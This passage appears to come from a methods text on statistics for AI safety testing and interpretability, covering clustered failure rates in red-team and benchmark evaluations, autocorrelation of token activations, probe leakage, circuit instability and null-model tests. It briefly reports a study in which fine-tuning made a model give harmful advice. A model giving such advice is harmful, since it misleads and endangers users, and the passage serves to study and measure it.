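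All these calculations assume independent prompts. Clustering concentrates failures in fewer families, which makes it easier for an unsafe model to pass. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent prompts. If the prompts come in 40 families of 25 with an ICC of 0.1, its chance rises to about 23% under the beta-binomial model. Kaur asks evaluators to report a bound adjusted for clustering alongside the exact bound for independent trials. When a test finds no failures, the adjusted bound still depends on an assumed ICC, so evaluators should report that assumption too.

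A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were at least three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

### Choosing the unit in a safety test

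When a tester adapts each prompt to the model's earlier replies, the prompts depend on one another. Kaur argues that the whole campaign then counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second independent trial would have to start with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

A few such trials can still be informative. Suppose a campaign would elicit harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same if the unsafe model failed on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%. Kaur chose these rates as an illustration. To use the argument, testers would have to measure the 90% rate on a model known to be unsafe. They would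 also have to estimate the 10% rate, because if both rates were 90%, a campaign that found nothing would be no evidence of safety.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 is an older example of an unclear unit of analysis. According to Kaur, Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each, or 1,640 in all. It flagged four prompts because the model had given a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four prompts out of 328 is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

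That interval describes the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response in five attempts, but users see individual responses. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, though it noted that about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were harmful. If every flagged prompt had at least one harmful response, the total was between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. Even with the exact total, an interval that treated the responses as independent would be too narrow, because they form 328 clusters of five. The interval for prompts would also be too narrow if some prompts shared a template.

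## Counting independent observations among token activations

A hundred web pages yield tens of thousands of activations in each layer of a language model. If a researcher gives each token a score, such as a probe's output or whether an SAE feature is active, the scores are clustered by document, much as benchmark questions are clustered by passage. But tokens also have an order, and nearby tokens are usually more alike than distant ones.

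### Why activations from one document are alike

Neighbouring activations are alike because the model computes them from nearly the same input. Each activation depends on its own token and the tokens before it, so the activations at tokens 500 and 501 share 500 tokens of input. A text also has properties that stay the same throughout, such as its language, subject, author and format. If activations carry information about the subject, they can carry it from the beginning of the text to the end.

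*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured the correlation between activations at different tokens in a small model trained on an artificial language. A program generated each 32-token sentence from a tree of hidden symbols, each of which governed a block of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. In the fourth of the model's five layers, the correlation fell in steps as the distance between tokens grew. It dropped by a factor of 7 between distances 3 and 4, where two tokens can no longer share a 4-token block, and by a factor of 13 between distances 7 and 8, where they can no longer share an 8-token block. The correlation therefore came largely from information about larger blocks of text that the model kept from one token to the next.

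Even in the untrained model, token activations in every layer after the first embedding step had a small positive correlation that was the same at all distances, because attention initially averages over the context that the tokens share.

### Autocorrelation and the design effect

The autocorrelation at lag k, written ρ_k, is the correlation between the scores of two tokens k positions apart in the same document. Both deviations are from the mean over all documents. The design effect for the average score of a text with T tokens follows from the variance of a sum:

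1. The text has T variances, each equal to σ². At each lag k it has T − k pairs of tokens, each counted in both orders, with covariance ρ_kσ².
2. The variance of the sum is therefore σ²[T + 2Σ(T − k)ρ_k], where k runs from 1 to T − 1.
3. Dividing by T² gives the variance of the mean, (σ²/T) × [1 + 2Σ(1 − k/T)ρ_k].

The bracket is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + 2Σ(1 − k/T)ρ_k.

If every ρ_k equals the same ρ, this becomes the familiar 1 + (T − 1)ρ. In general it equals 1 + (T − 1)ρ̄, where ρ̄ is the average correlation over all pairs of tokens in the text. The same formula applies to the average over many independent documents of equal length.

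Suppose ρ_k = 0.9^k. The correlation is then 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, 0.35 between tokens ten apart, and below 0.01 between tokens 44 apart. In a long text, the sum 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … approaches 9, so the design effect approaches 1 + 2 × 9 = 19. The text then provides about one effective observation per 19 tokens, and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 4.4. For a text of 500 tokens, the exact design effect is 18.6, which gives an effective sample size of about 27.

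### The part that does not decay

Some correlation between tokens in the same document does not fade with distance, because documents differ in their average score. A feature that responds to legal language is active more often throughout a contract than throughout a recipe, so two tokens from the contract remain correlated however far apart they are. One long book is therefore less useful than many short articles with the same total length. If all correlation faded as described above, the two would be equally useful, and a book of 50,000 tokens would count as about 2,600 independent ones.

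Let b be the share of the variance that lies between documents, and let r_k be the autocorrelation of what remains after subtracting each document's own long-run mean. Then

ρ_k = b + (1 − b)r_k.

The second term fades with distance, but b doesn't.

Suppose a researcher has 100 documents of 500 tokens each, with b = 0.05 and no other correlation. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95, so the 50,000 tokens are equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones. If the remaining 95% of the variance also has autocorrelation 0.9^k at lag k, the design effect rises to 42.7 and the effective sample size falls to about 1,170.

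A between-document share of b = 5% reduces the effective sample size more here than the strong correlation between neighbours does, because it applies to all 499 other tokens in the document. It looks negligible in a plot of the autocorrelation, which would fall from about 0.9 to 0.05 and stay there. It also limits the effective sample size for D documents to at most D/b, which is 2,000 for 100 documents and only 20 for the book.

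### More documents or more tokens

The table shows 50,000 tokens divided among different numbers of documents. Each document contributes one continuous stretch of text, and 5% of the variance is between documents in every case.

| Documents | Tokens from each | Effective sample size, no other correlation | Effective sample size, with 0.9^k within documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 200 | 190 |
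| 100 | 500 | 1,900 | 1,170 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 14,500 | 2,900 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 34,500 | 6,700 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

For 100 documents of 500 tokens each, the value in the last column is 1,170. Doubling the number of tokens by doubling the length of each stretch raises it only to about 1,470, while doubling the number of documents instead raises it to about 2,340.

Spacing the tokens out also helps. Ten tokens from each of 5,000 documents are worth about 6,700 independent tokens if adjacent, but about 34,000 if at least 50 positions apart. Spacing removes nearly all of the correlation that fades with distance, but not the correlation that comes from the document's mean. The model still has to read the text before each chosen token, so spacing saves more storage than computing time.

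*ICA Lens* (2026) uses a design of this kind to fit a dictionary of directions in activation space. For each model, the researchers cut the 10,000 documents in Pile-10k to at most 1,024 tokens each and recorded one million activations at random positions, or about 100 per document on average. Taking every token instead would have reached one million activations with far fewer documents.

### How long the correlation lasts in real models

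Activations in real text are highly predictable from their context. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on samples from the Pile, a large public collection of English text. For each activation, they found the combination of preceding activations that best reproduced it. With 500 tokens of context, these combinations explained up to 80% of the variance.

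No formula converts that figure into a design effect, and it is not a correlation between tokens. For example, if ρ_k = 0.9^k, the previous token's score alone can predict 81% of the variance in the current one, and the design effect is about 19. A score with ρ_k = (−0.9)^k is equally predictable, but it tends to change sign from one token to the next, so neighbouring deviations cancel in the average and the design effect is about 0.05.

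The 80% is also somewhat inflated because the method fits up to 500 coefficients to the same activation it has to reproduce. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so even 500 unrelated random directions would reproduce about 22% of a random vector. In a harder test, Lubana and colleagues trained a module that built each activation from a weighted average of information about earlier tokens. The module explained 29% of the variance on stories, 33% on code and 40% on web text.

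They also found that the autocorrelation depended on position, so tokens ten apart near the start of a text were correlated differently from tokens ten apart later on. The design-effect formula still holds for the average if ρ_k is the covariance averaged over all pairs at lag k, divided by the average variance. But an estimate from the first 100 tokens of each document may not apply to the next 900.

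Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, followed single features instead of whole activations. They trained two types of SAE on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and recorded how strongly activations pointed in a feature's direction at various distances after the feature had been active. Their measure is

(average signal k tokens later − baseline)/(average signal when active − baseline),

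where the baseline is the average over all tokens. A value of 1 means that the signal has not faded, and a value of 0 means that it has returned to the baseline.

In documents from the Pile, the median feature's signal was still clearly above the baseline after 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. As a control, the researchers joined sentences from different documents, so that each sentence was coherent but the text as a whole was not. In this mixed text, the signal fell to about zero well before 512 tokens. This suggests that the long-lasting part of the signal comes from the document rather than from sentence structure, although a model may also process unrelated sentences differently from ordinary prose.

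The signal faded roughly as k^−0.32 in real documents and as k^−0.87 to k^−0.92 in the control. If a score's autocorrelation fell as slowly as k^−0.32, the design effect would keep growing with the length of the text, and doubling a long text would raise its effective sample size by only about 25%. This is an illustration, because the measure relates whether a feature is active to a later signal and is not the autocorrelation of either. Measurements at eight distances up to 512 tokens also cannot clearly distinguish a slow decline from one that levels off above zero.

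Cagnetta and Acevedo's results suggest that the autocorrelation of token activations levels off in deep layers. Their study covered five models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters, using text from the Pile and from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In each layer, they compared the last activation of a sample with the activation k tokens earlier and averaged this over 500 samples. In the shallowest layers, the autocorrelation faded within a few tokens. In the deepest, it settled at a level that persisted across the whole sample. The sum of the autocorrelation over all lags grew roughly steadily with depth in every model.

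Cagnetta and Acevedo isolated the constant part by shuffling the tokens' positions within each sample, which removes any effect of distance but leaves the sample's mean unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, the autocorrelation after shuffling was the same at every lag and higher in deeper layers. When they also subtracted each sample's mean, the autocorrelation vanished. The value after shuffling is the average correlation over all pairs of tokens in a sample, which is the ρ̄ in the design effect for the average activation, 1 + (T − 1)ρ̄. This design effect does not depend on the order of the tokens.

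With the sample means subtracted and no shuffling, the remaining correlation grew through the first half of the network and then levelled off. The continued growth seen in the deepest layers before subtraction was therefore due to what a whole sample has in common. A study of a late layer will probably need more documents than a study of an early one to reach the same precision.

How long a feature stays active is a poor guide to how many independent observations its activations provide. Among the 1,000 most active features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average run of consecutive active tokens was only 1.1 tokens long in the first layer and at most about 1.8 in later ones. These short runs are not necessarily separate observations, because a feature can switch on and off many times in one document in response to the same subject. Luo and colleagues' results show that the underlying signal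 can outlast a single run by hundreds of tokens.

### Why each score needs its own estimate

None of these researchers set out to compute an effective sample size, and their figures can't replace an estimate for a particular feature or probe. Cagnetta and Acevedo's autocorrelation describes a whole activation vector. It averages the autocorrelations in different directions, weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it.

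Suppose a tenth of the variance lies in directions where any two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.5, and the rest lies in directions with no correlation. The correlation for the whole vector is then 0.05, which gives an effective sample size of about 1,900 for 100 documents of 500 tokens. But the effective sample size is about 200 for a probe that reads one of the correlated directions, where the design effect is 250, and 50,000 for a probe that reads one of the others.

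Features differ in how much their activity carries over from one token to the next. Luo and colleagues fitted a weight for how much each feature's activity at one token helped to reconstruct the next activation. Depending on the model and type of SAE, the weight was positive for 76% to 91% of features, and the rest carried nothing forward in the same direction. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that removing a single long-lasting feature from the activations lowered the autocorrelation during its active run by only 3% to 13%, so most of the correlation lay in other directions.

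Even for one score, the effective sample size can change with the question a researcher asks. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) used a model that finds names in text to score 14,041 sentences from 946 documents. Noonan then repeatedly drew whole documents until they contained about 1,000 sentences and used those sentences to set a cutoff.

| Cutoff | Correlation between sentences of being below it | Effective size of about 1,000 sentences |
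|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.135 | 217 |
| 80th percentile | 0.083 | 326 |
| 90th percentile | 0.037 | 485 |
| 95th percentile | 0.027 | 621 |

The correlation can also be higher for whether a score passes a threshold than for the score itself. On reading-comprehension questions grouped by paragraph, Noonan found an ICC of −0.003 for a model's raw scores but 0.064 for whether they were above the 90th percentile. If a monitoring system raises an alarm whenever a probe's output passes a threshold, the estimate should therefore use the alarms rather than the raw output.

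### Making the estimate

The clustered standard error used for benchmark scores also works for tokens, with the document as the cluster. It doesn't require a model of how the autocorrelation fades, because each document's total already reflects the correlation at every lag.

1. Choose the score that the claim is about, such as whether the feature is active or whether the probe is wrong, and compute it for every sampled token.
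2. Label each token with its original document. If the software cuts long documents into pieces, all the pieces belong to one cluster.
3. Decide what to do with the first token of each piece. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that its activation can be ten to a hundred times larger than a typical one, so it can dominate an average.
4. Apply the shortcut for the clustered standard error, with the correction for the number of clusters, and work out the design effect and effective sample size from its ratio to the naive standard error.

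Suppose that in 100 documents of 500 tokens each, a feature is active on 100 tokens, and that these are all in four documents, with 25 in each. The feature is then active on 0.2% of tokens, which is a realistic rate. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points and reports average rates of 0.44% for features that reappeared and 0.18% for those that didn't.

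With one active token expected per document, the deviation is +24 in each of four documents and −1 in each of the other 96. The squared deviations sum to 2,400, which gives a clustered standard error of 0.098 percentage points, compared with a naive 0.020. The design effect is 24, which corresponds to an ICC of just under 0.05. The naive 95% interval runs from 0.16% to 0.24%, and the clustered one from almost zero to 0.39%. Even the wider interval is only a rough guide, because all the active tokens are in four documents.

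The autocorrelation at a few lags can show whether wider spacing between sampled tokens would help or whether more documents are needed. Wider spacing will recover most of the lost information if the autocorrelation is close to zero at 100 tokens, but if it has levelled off above zero, only adding documents will recover that information.

This calculation has to use deviations from the mean over all documents, because a single document contains no information about how much documents differ. Software for time series usually subtracts the mean of the series it receives. If that series is a single document, the subtraction removes the part of the correlation that doesn't fade. The design-effect formula, applied to every lag, then gives exactly zero for any data, because the deviations from a document's own mean add up to zero.

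### When correlation between tokens matters

Correlation does little harm when a researcher fits an SAE to a very large and varied corpus. Lubana and colleagues trained each SAE on a billion activations, and Luo and colleagues used about 500 million tokens. Even with a design effect of 43, 500 million tokens would carry as much information as about 12 million independent ones. Correlation makes the average reconstruction error noisier but doesn't bias it. Luo and colleagues also shuffled the tokens before training their standard SAEs, which steadies training by mixing documents within each batch but adds no information.

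A large dataset can still contain only a small sample for a rare feature. If a subject appears in only thirty of the training documents, everything the SAE learns about it comes from those thirty documents, even if they contain 100,000 tokens.

Lubana and colleagues raise a different objection to standard SAEs. It concerns which features an SAE finds rather than how precisely a researcher can measure them, and more data would not resolve it. They argue that the training objective treats tokens as independent and so favours features that change quickly. When they grouped the tokens of short stories by their SAE features, the groups mostly reflected the words themselves. A method that allowed for correlation over time produced groups that matched events in the stories.

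Document-level correlation also matters less for comparisons within documents. Suppose a researcher tests whether a feature is more active on nouns than on other words. Most documents contain both, so a document's overall activation level largely cancels in the difference. The approximate formula for regressions, 1 + (m − 1)ρₓρ, gives an inflation of 1.5 for documents of 500 tokens with ρ = 0.05 if the within-document correlation of being a noun, ρₓ, is 0.02. For a comparison between French and English documents, ρₓ is 1 and the inflation is 26. The approximation does not account for the possibility that the difference between nouns and other words varies between documents.

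The risk is greatest when researchers test a feature on a few texts. To describe what a feature responds to, they commonly show a language model passages where the feature is most active and ask for an explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) draws ten passages from the 100 with the highest activation. One method in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses the top 16 passages from a scan of 10 million tokens, with no more than one per document. Those 16 passages contain about 1,000 tokens, but they provide at most 16 independent observations for a claim about what kind of text activates the feature.

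Without the limit of one passage per document, all 16 passages could come from the same patent ruling, and the explainer could not distinguish a feature for patents from one for legal language or for that particular case. Testing the explanation on more passages from the same ruling wouldn't reveal the mistake, because an explanation that is too narrow would still predict the activations there well.

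## Testing claims about probes, circuits and features

Correlated examples cause two errors when researchers test a probe. The first is leakage, where related examples appear in both the training and the test data. The probe can then do well just by recognising them, which biases its score. If the related examples are all in the test data, the score may be unbiased, but a confidence interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

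Splitting the data by group, so that all examples from one document, template or person go either to training or to testing, prevents leakage between them. A cluster bootstrap or clustered standard error accounts for the grouping when computing the interval, which would otherwise be too narrow. A study may need both, because neither replaces the other. Suppose a probe is right on 80% of 2,000 test sentences from 100 documents not used in training. There is no leakage, but if its errors have an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the interval is ±3.0 points instead of ±1.8. Testing on one sentence from each of 2,000 documents would remove the clustering, but the score would still be biased if the training data included other sentences from those documents.

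### How leakage inflates a score

Studies of probes often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured how much the AUROC depends on how the data are split. Its probes used a model's internal state to detect incorrect answers to questions about scientists. A random split assigned each question separately, while a split by person kept all questions about one scientist together.

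| Model | Method | AUROC, split by person | AUROC, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Small neural network | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Llama | Perturbation | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Mistral | Small neural network | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral | Perturbation | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Qwen | Small neural network | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| Qwen | Perturbation | 0.861 | 0.887 |

The random split raised the neural network's AUROC by 0.14 to 0.19, but the perturbation method's by less than 0.03. A likely reason is that a model answers much more accurately about some scientists than others, so a probe that identifies the person can often predict whether the answer is right. Leakage also distorted the comparison between methods. The perturbation method led by at least 0.14 on every model with the split by person, but with the random split it was nearly tied with the neural network on Llama and Qwen and fell behind it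 on Mistral.

Exact duplicates are the extreme case of dependent samples. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) included a control in which a probe had to tell apart two models fine-tuned on random portions of unrelated data. The probe should have done little better than guessing, but its AUROC was close to 1. Some activation vectors were bit-for-bit identical, and the random split had put copies in both the training and test data. Keeping each set of duplicates on the same side of the split removed the leak.

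Splitting by group doesn't always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in worked solutions, with several variants of each problem. Keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in any of five models, and detection remained nearly perfect. These probes evidently didn't rely on recognising the problem.

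### A leak that pushed accuracy below chance

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found a leak with the opposite effect. The training data came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that alters passages to contradict facts a model has learned. Each example has one version with a conflict and one without, and a probe was trained to distinguish them using the activation at the last token of the prompt. There were 852 activations in all.

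When Yen split the rows at random, the probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, about half of what guessing would achieve. Splitting by example, which keeps both versions of each example together, gave an accuracy of 0.56.

This happens because the two versions have nearly the same activation but opposite labels. If both are in the training data, their effects on the probe largely cancel. If only one is, the probe learns to give its label to activations in that region, and then gives the same label to the other version in the test data, where that label is wrong. Suppose the random split used 80% of the rows for training, so that about 80% of test rows had their other version in the training data. If accuracy on the remaining test rows was 0.56, the probe must have been right on only about 17% of the test rows whose other version was in the training data.

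Leakage therefore inflates the score when members of a group tend to have the same label, as questions about one scientist probably do, and lowers it when their labels tend to differ. The effect matters most when the probe has little other information to use, as at layer 8. At the best layer, accuracy with the split by example was about 0.88.

The same study shows that leakage and narrow intervals are separate problems, since it had a leak that changed accuracy by more than 30 points but its clustered and naive intervals were practically the same. Yen applied the probe to claims that a model had extracted from biographies. Resampling the claims gave an interval of 0.863 to 0.940 for the AUROC, and resampling the people they described gave 0.866 to 0.939. Clustering by person made almost no difference because the 67 positive claims concerned 63 people.

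Resampling the test data also leaves out variation from the training data. When Yen retrained the probe on 20 different splits, the AUROC on the biographies had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the layer. An interval from the test data alone describes only one trained probe, so to support a claim about how well probes of this kind work, researchers need to train repeatedly on different groups.

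### How researchers find and score a circuit

Researchers usually look for a circuit with prompts made from templates. A standard task is indirect object identification, where the model has to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to". The search treats the model as a network whose edges carry information from one component to another. GPT-2 small, a common test model, has 32,491 edges at the level of detail that one recent study used. A typical procedure is:

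1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version, for example one with different names.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace the value on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. The edge's score is the resulting change in the output, such as the change in the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom".
3. Repeat this for every edge and average each edge's scores over all prompts.
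4. Keep the edges with the largest average effects. These form the circuit.
5. Disable everything else and compare the circuit's answers with those of the full model. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which they differ.

Because step 2 takes so many runs, researchers often estimate the scores from gradients instead, in a method called edge attribution patching.

The average in step 3 has a standard error. Suppose an edge's score varies across prompts with a standard deviation equal to its mean. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is 10% of the mean. If the 100 prompts are instead 20 variants of each of five templates and the ICC is 0.3, the design effect is 6.7 and the standard error is 26% of the mean. Step 4 keeps or drops each edge by comparing its average with a cutoff, so edges near the cutoff may enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

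### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this instability in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and choosing a year later than a given one. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of exact edge scores across prompts was about half their mean. With edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

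They then changed the prompts in three ways and repeated the whole search each time. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement, 100 times | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same kind of source | 0.790 | 30% |
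| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means that each shares about 72% of its edges with the other. Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in the prompts' meaning. But new datasets contain sampling noise too. A bootstrap is meant to imitate a new dataset of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar. The new datasets may have been larger. The averages also cover different tasks, since the subject-verb agreement task had no paraphrased prompts.

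The bootstrap resampled individual prompts, so the index doesn't show how much a circuit depends on the choice of templates. Measuring that would have required resampling whole templates.

The circuits also depended on analytic settings. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from seven combinations of settings with a median circuit for each task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the Jaccard index fell as low as 0.071. These circuits were very small, with 3 to 12 edges for indirect object identification, so a few edges could change the index a lot. Their outputs also differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts in that task, so they are weak examples of circuits that explain a behaviour.

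Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. This would be a useful minimum, but a circuit could meet it simply because all the prompts come from a few templates.

### Different settings, different circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. The study tried combinations of seven published analytic choices, including the search method, how edges were disabled, the evaluation metric and the random seed. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement, like one a company might file with a regulator, about which layers dominate and how widely the behaviour is distributed.

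Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the second most common to late layers. The median Jaccard index was only 0.04.

Mahale computed the interval for the 73.2% by resampling combinations rather than pairs, which gives about ±0.7 percentage points. The 7,561 combinations form 28.6 million pairs, and treating these as independent would give ±0.02 points. That would be too narrow, because each combination appears in thousands of pairs. The ±0.7 interval applies only to the chosen grid, because analysts' choices aren't a random sample.

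The random seed determined which prompts the search used. When Mahale compared only combinations with the same seed, the disagreement fell by 0.09 percentage points, so most of it would remain if all analysts used the same prompts. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered the disagreement to 59.4%. The small drop from fixing the seed doesn't prove that the choice of prompts is harmless, because its effect can be hard to see among larger ones. A direct test would vary only the seed.

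Different circuits can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt. They sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens in proportion to that frequency. They ran three circuit searches for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

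Circuits found on one token-frequency band generally worked on the others, even though the circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits that did the same computation, so different edges don't necessarily mean different mechanisms.

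*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1, so A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so does B alone. No number of ordinary prompts can show which of them is "the" circuit, but interventions can show that neither is complete. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which would not happen if the circuit contained only B. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so the only circuit that passes both tests contains both components.

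Mahale, by contrast, found almost no correlation between what different circuits did. The two results are compatible because Mahale's circuits came from many methods and ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, while Makou and colleagues used a single search algorithm.

Only some of the variation in these studies concerns sample size:

| What changed | Studied by | Would more prompts reduce the variation? |
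|---|---|---|
| Which prompts the search used | Méloux and colleagues, Mahale | Yes, especially prompts from new templates |
| Wording of the prompts | Méloux and colleagues | Only if they add new wordings |
| Repeated searches within a frequency band | Makou and colleagues | Perhaps, but not where several circuits work equally well |
| Frequency of the tokens | Makou and colleagues | No, this changes the population of prompts |
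| Search method, metric, way of disabling edges | Méloux and colleagues, Mahale | No, these change what the search measures |

### Heads and layers as observations

Some claims are about a model's components rather than its prompts. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and retrieval heads are the ones that copy a needed fact from far back in the text. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, asked whether retrieval heads differ from other heads in the size of their query weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to. A t-test that treats every head as independent is suspect because heads in the same layer receive the same input.

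Bayram therefore used what the paper calls a layer-clustered permutation test:

1. Label each head as a retrieval head or not, and compute the difference in average query weight between the two groups.
2. Shuffle the labels among the heads of each layer, so that every layer keeps its number of retrieval heads.
3. Recompute the difference, and repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

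Bayram classified 42 of LLaMA-2-7B's 1,024 heads as retrieval heads. Their query weights were 0.47 standard deviations larger than those of the other heads. A t-test of this difference gave p = 0.000007, but a permutation test gave p = 0.43. Bayram attributes the discrepancy to pseudoreplication.

Differences between layers explain the result better. If 43% of shuffles gave a difference of at least 0.47 standard deviations, the typical shuffled difference must have been close to 0.47, not zero. Shuffling within layers leaves differences between layers intact, so the retrieval heads must mostly be in layers where all heads have large query weights. The t-test result therefore reflected a difference between layers rather than between types of head, and would have done so even if the heads within each layer were independent. In the terms used for benchmarks, shuffling within layers treats them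 as strata, not clusters.

The result for LLaMA-3.1-8B supports the same conclusion. Its p-value of 0.9998 means that nearly every shuffle gave a larger difference than the real labels did, which would be very unlikely if the labels didn't matter, although Bayram reads it as no effect. The retrieval heads in this model probably have smaller query weights than other heads in the same layers. The correlation between query weights and retrieval scores, adjusted for layer, is −0.15, which supports this interpretation.

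A researcher could also allow for dependence within layers by computing the difference between retrieval heads and other heads in each layer, then applying a sign-flip test across layers. Each layer would count as one observation, so LLaMA-2 would provide at most 32 observations.

LLaMA-2's 1,024 heads are a complete list for a claim about that model, but together they provide only one observation for a claim about language models in general. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same point about circuits and treats the trained model as the sampled unit. He examined heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine training runs per size that differed only in their random seeds. These heads appeared at a similar stage in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions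 in the network varied more. A researcher who had studied only one run could not have known which of these findings would generalize. Even nine runs support a claim only about models with the same design and training data.

### Prompts as the unit in a study of harmful answers

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied which directions in a model's activations make it give harmful advice. The study treats a prompt, together with its paraphrases and all the answers to it, as one observation. The difference in counts is large:

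| Data | Rows | Prompts | Rows per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers after fine-tuning | 5,200 | 8 | 650 |
| Answers in the intervention experiments | 2,100 | 83 | 25 |
| Pairs of good and bad answers | 195 | 75 | 2.6 |

If all answers to a prompt agreed, the row-level standard error for the 5,200 answers would be about 25 times too small.

In one experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing certain weights and measured how much less the model favoured harmful answers. The one-sided p-value was 0.033 over rows and 0.052 over prompts, so only the row-level result was significant at the 5% level. The estimated effect was larger over prompts (−0.647) than over rows (−0.541), because averaging within prompts changes how much each prompt counts.

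Another experiment tested whether an edit reduced harmful answers more than it damaged the model's ability to portray a harmful character. The row-level interval fell entirely within a range that Nadaf had defined in advance as negligible, which would have supported a claim of no meaningful difference. The interval over prompts extended beyond that range, so Nadaf doesn't make the claim. Intervals that are too narrow can lead researchers to conclude too soon that there is no effect, as well as to mistake noise for an effect.

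In the last case, a model gave harmful answers in 26.9% of 670 responses to 52 prompts. Nadaf had not kept the individual judgments and so could not run a cluster bootstrap. The paper instead gives a Wilson interval for 52 observations, one per prompt, from 16.7% to 40.2%. Treating all 670 responses as independent would have given 23.7% to 30.4%.

### Dead salmons and null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the scan with methods common at the time. Some points in its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately tested very many points without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches can produce plausible explanations of networks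 with random weights.

Correcting for multiple comparisons is enough in the salmon example, but it can't compensate for standard errors that ignore clustering. Suppose a researcher tests 16,000 SAE features on data with a design effect of 6.7, and none of the features has a real effect. A naive test at the 5% level will flag about 45% of them. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about p = 0.000003, but roughly 7% of the features, or more than 1,100, will still pass. With correct standard errors, the expected number of features that pass the corrected threshold is 0.05.

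The paper's main remedy is a null model, a network that lacks the mechanism under study but is otherwise similar. The researcher applies the whole method to the real network and to B null networks. If k of the null networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). The null network can have random weights in all or only some layers. Other options are to rotate the activations at random, use a partly trained model or shuffle the labels. Each option tests a different hypothesis, so the paper recommends that researchers report which they chose.

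It demonstrates the test on three probing tasks, with 100 null networks each:

- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on BERT with random weights.
- **Parts of speech.** Only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the null.
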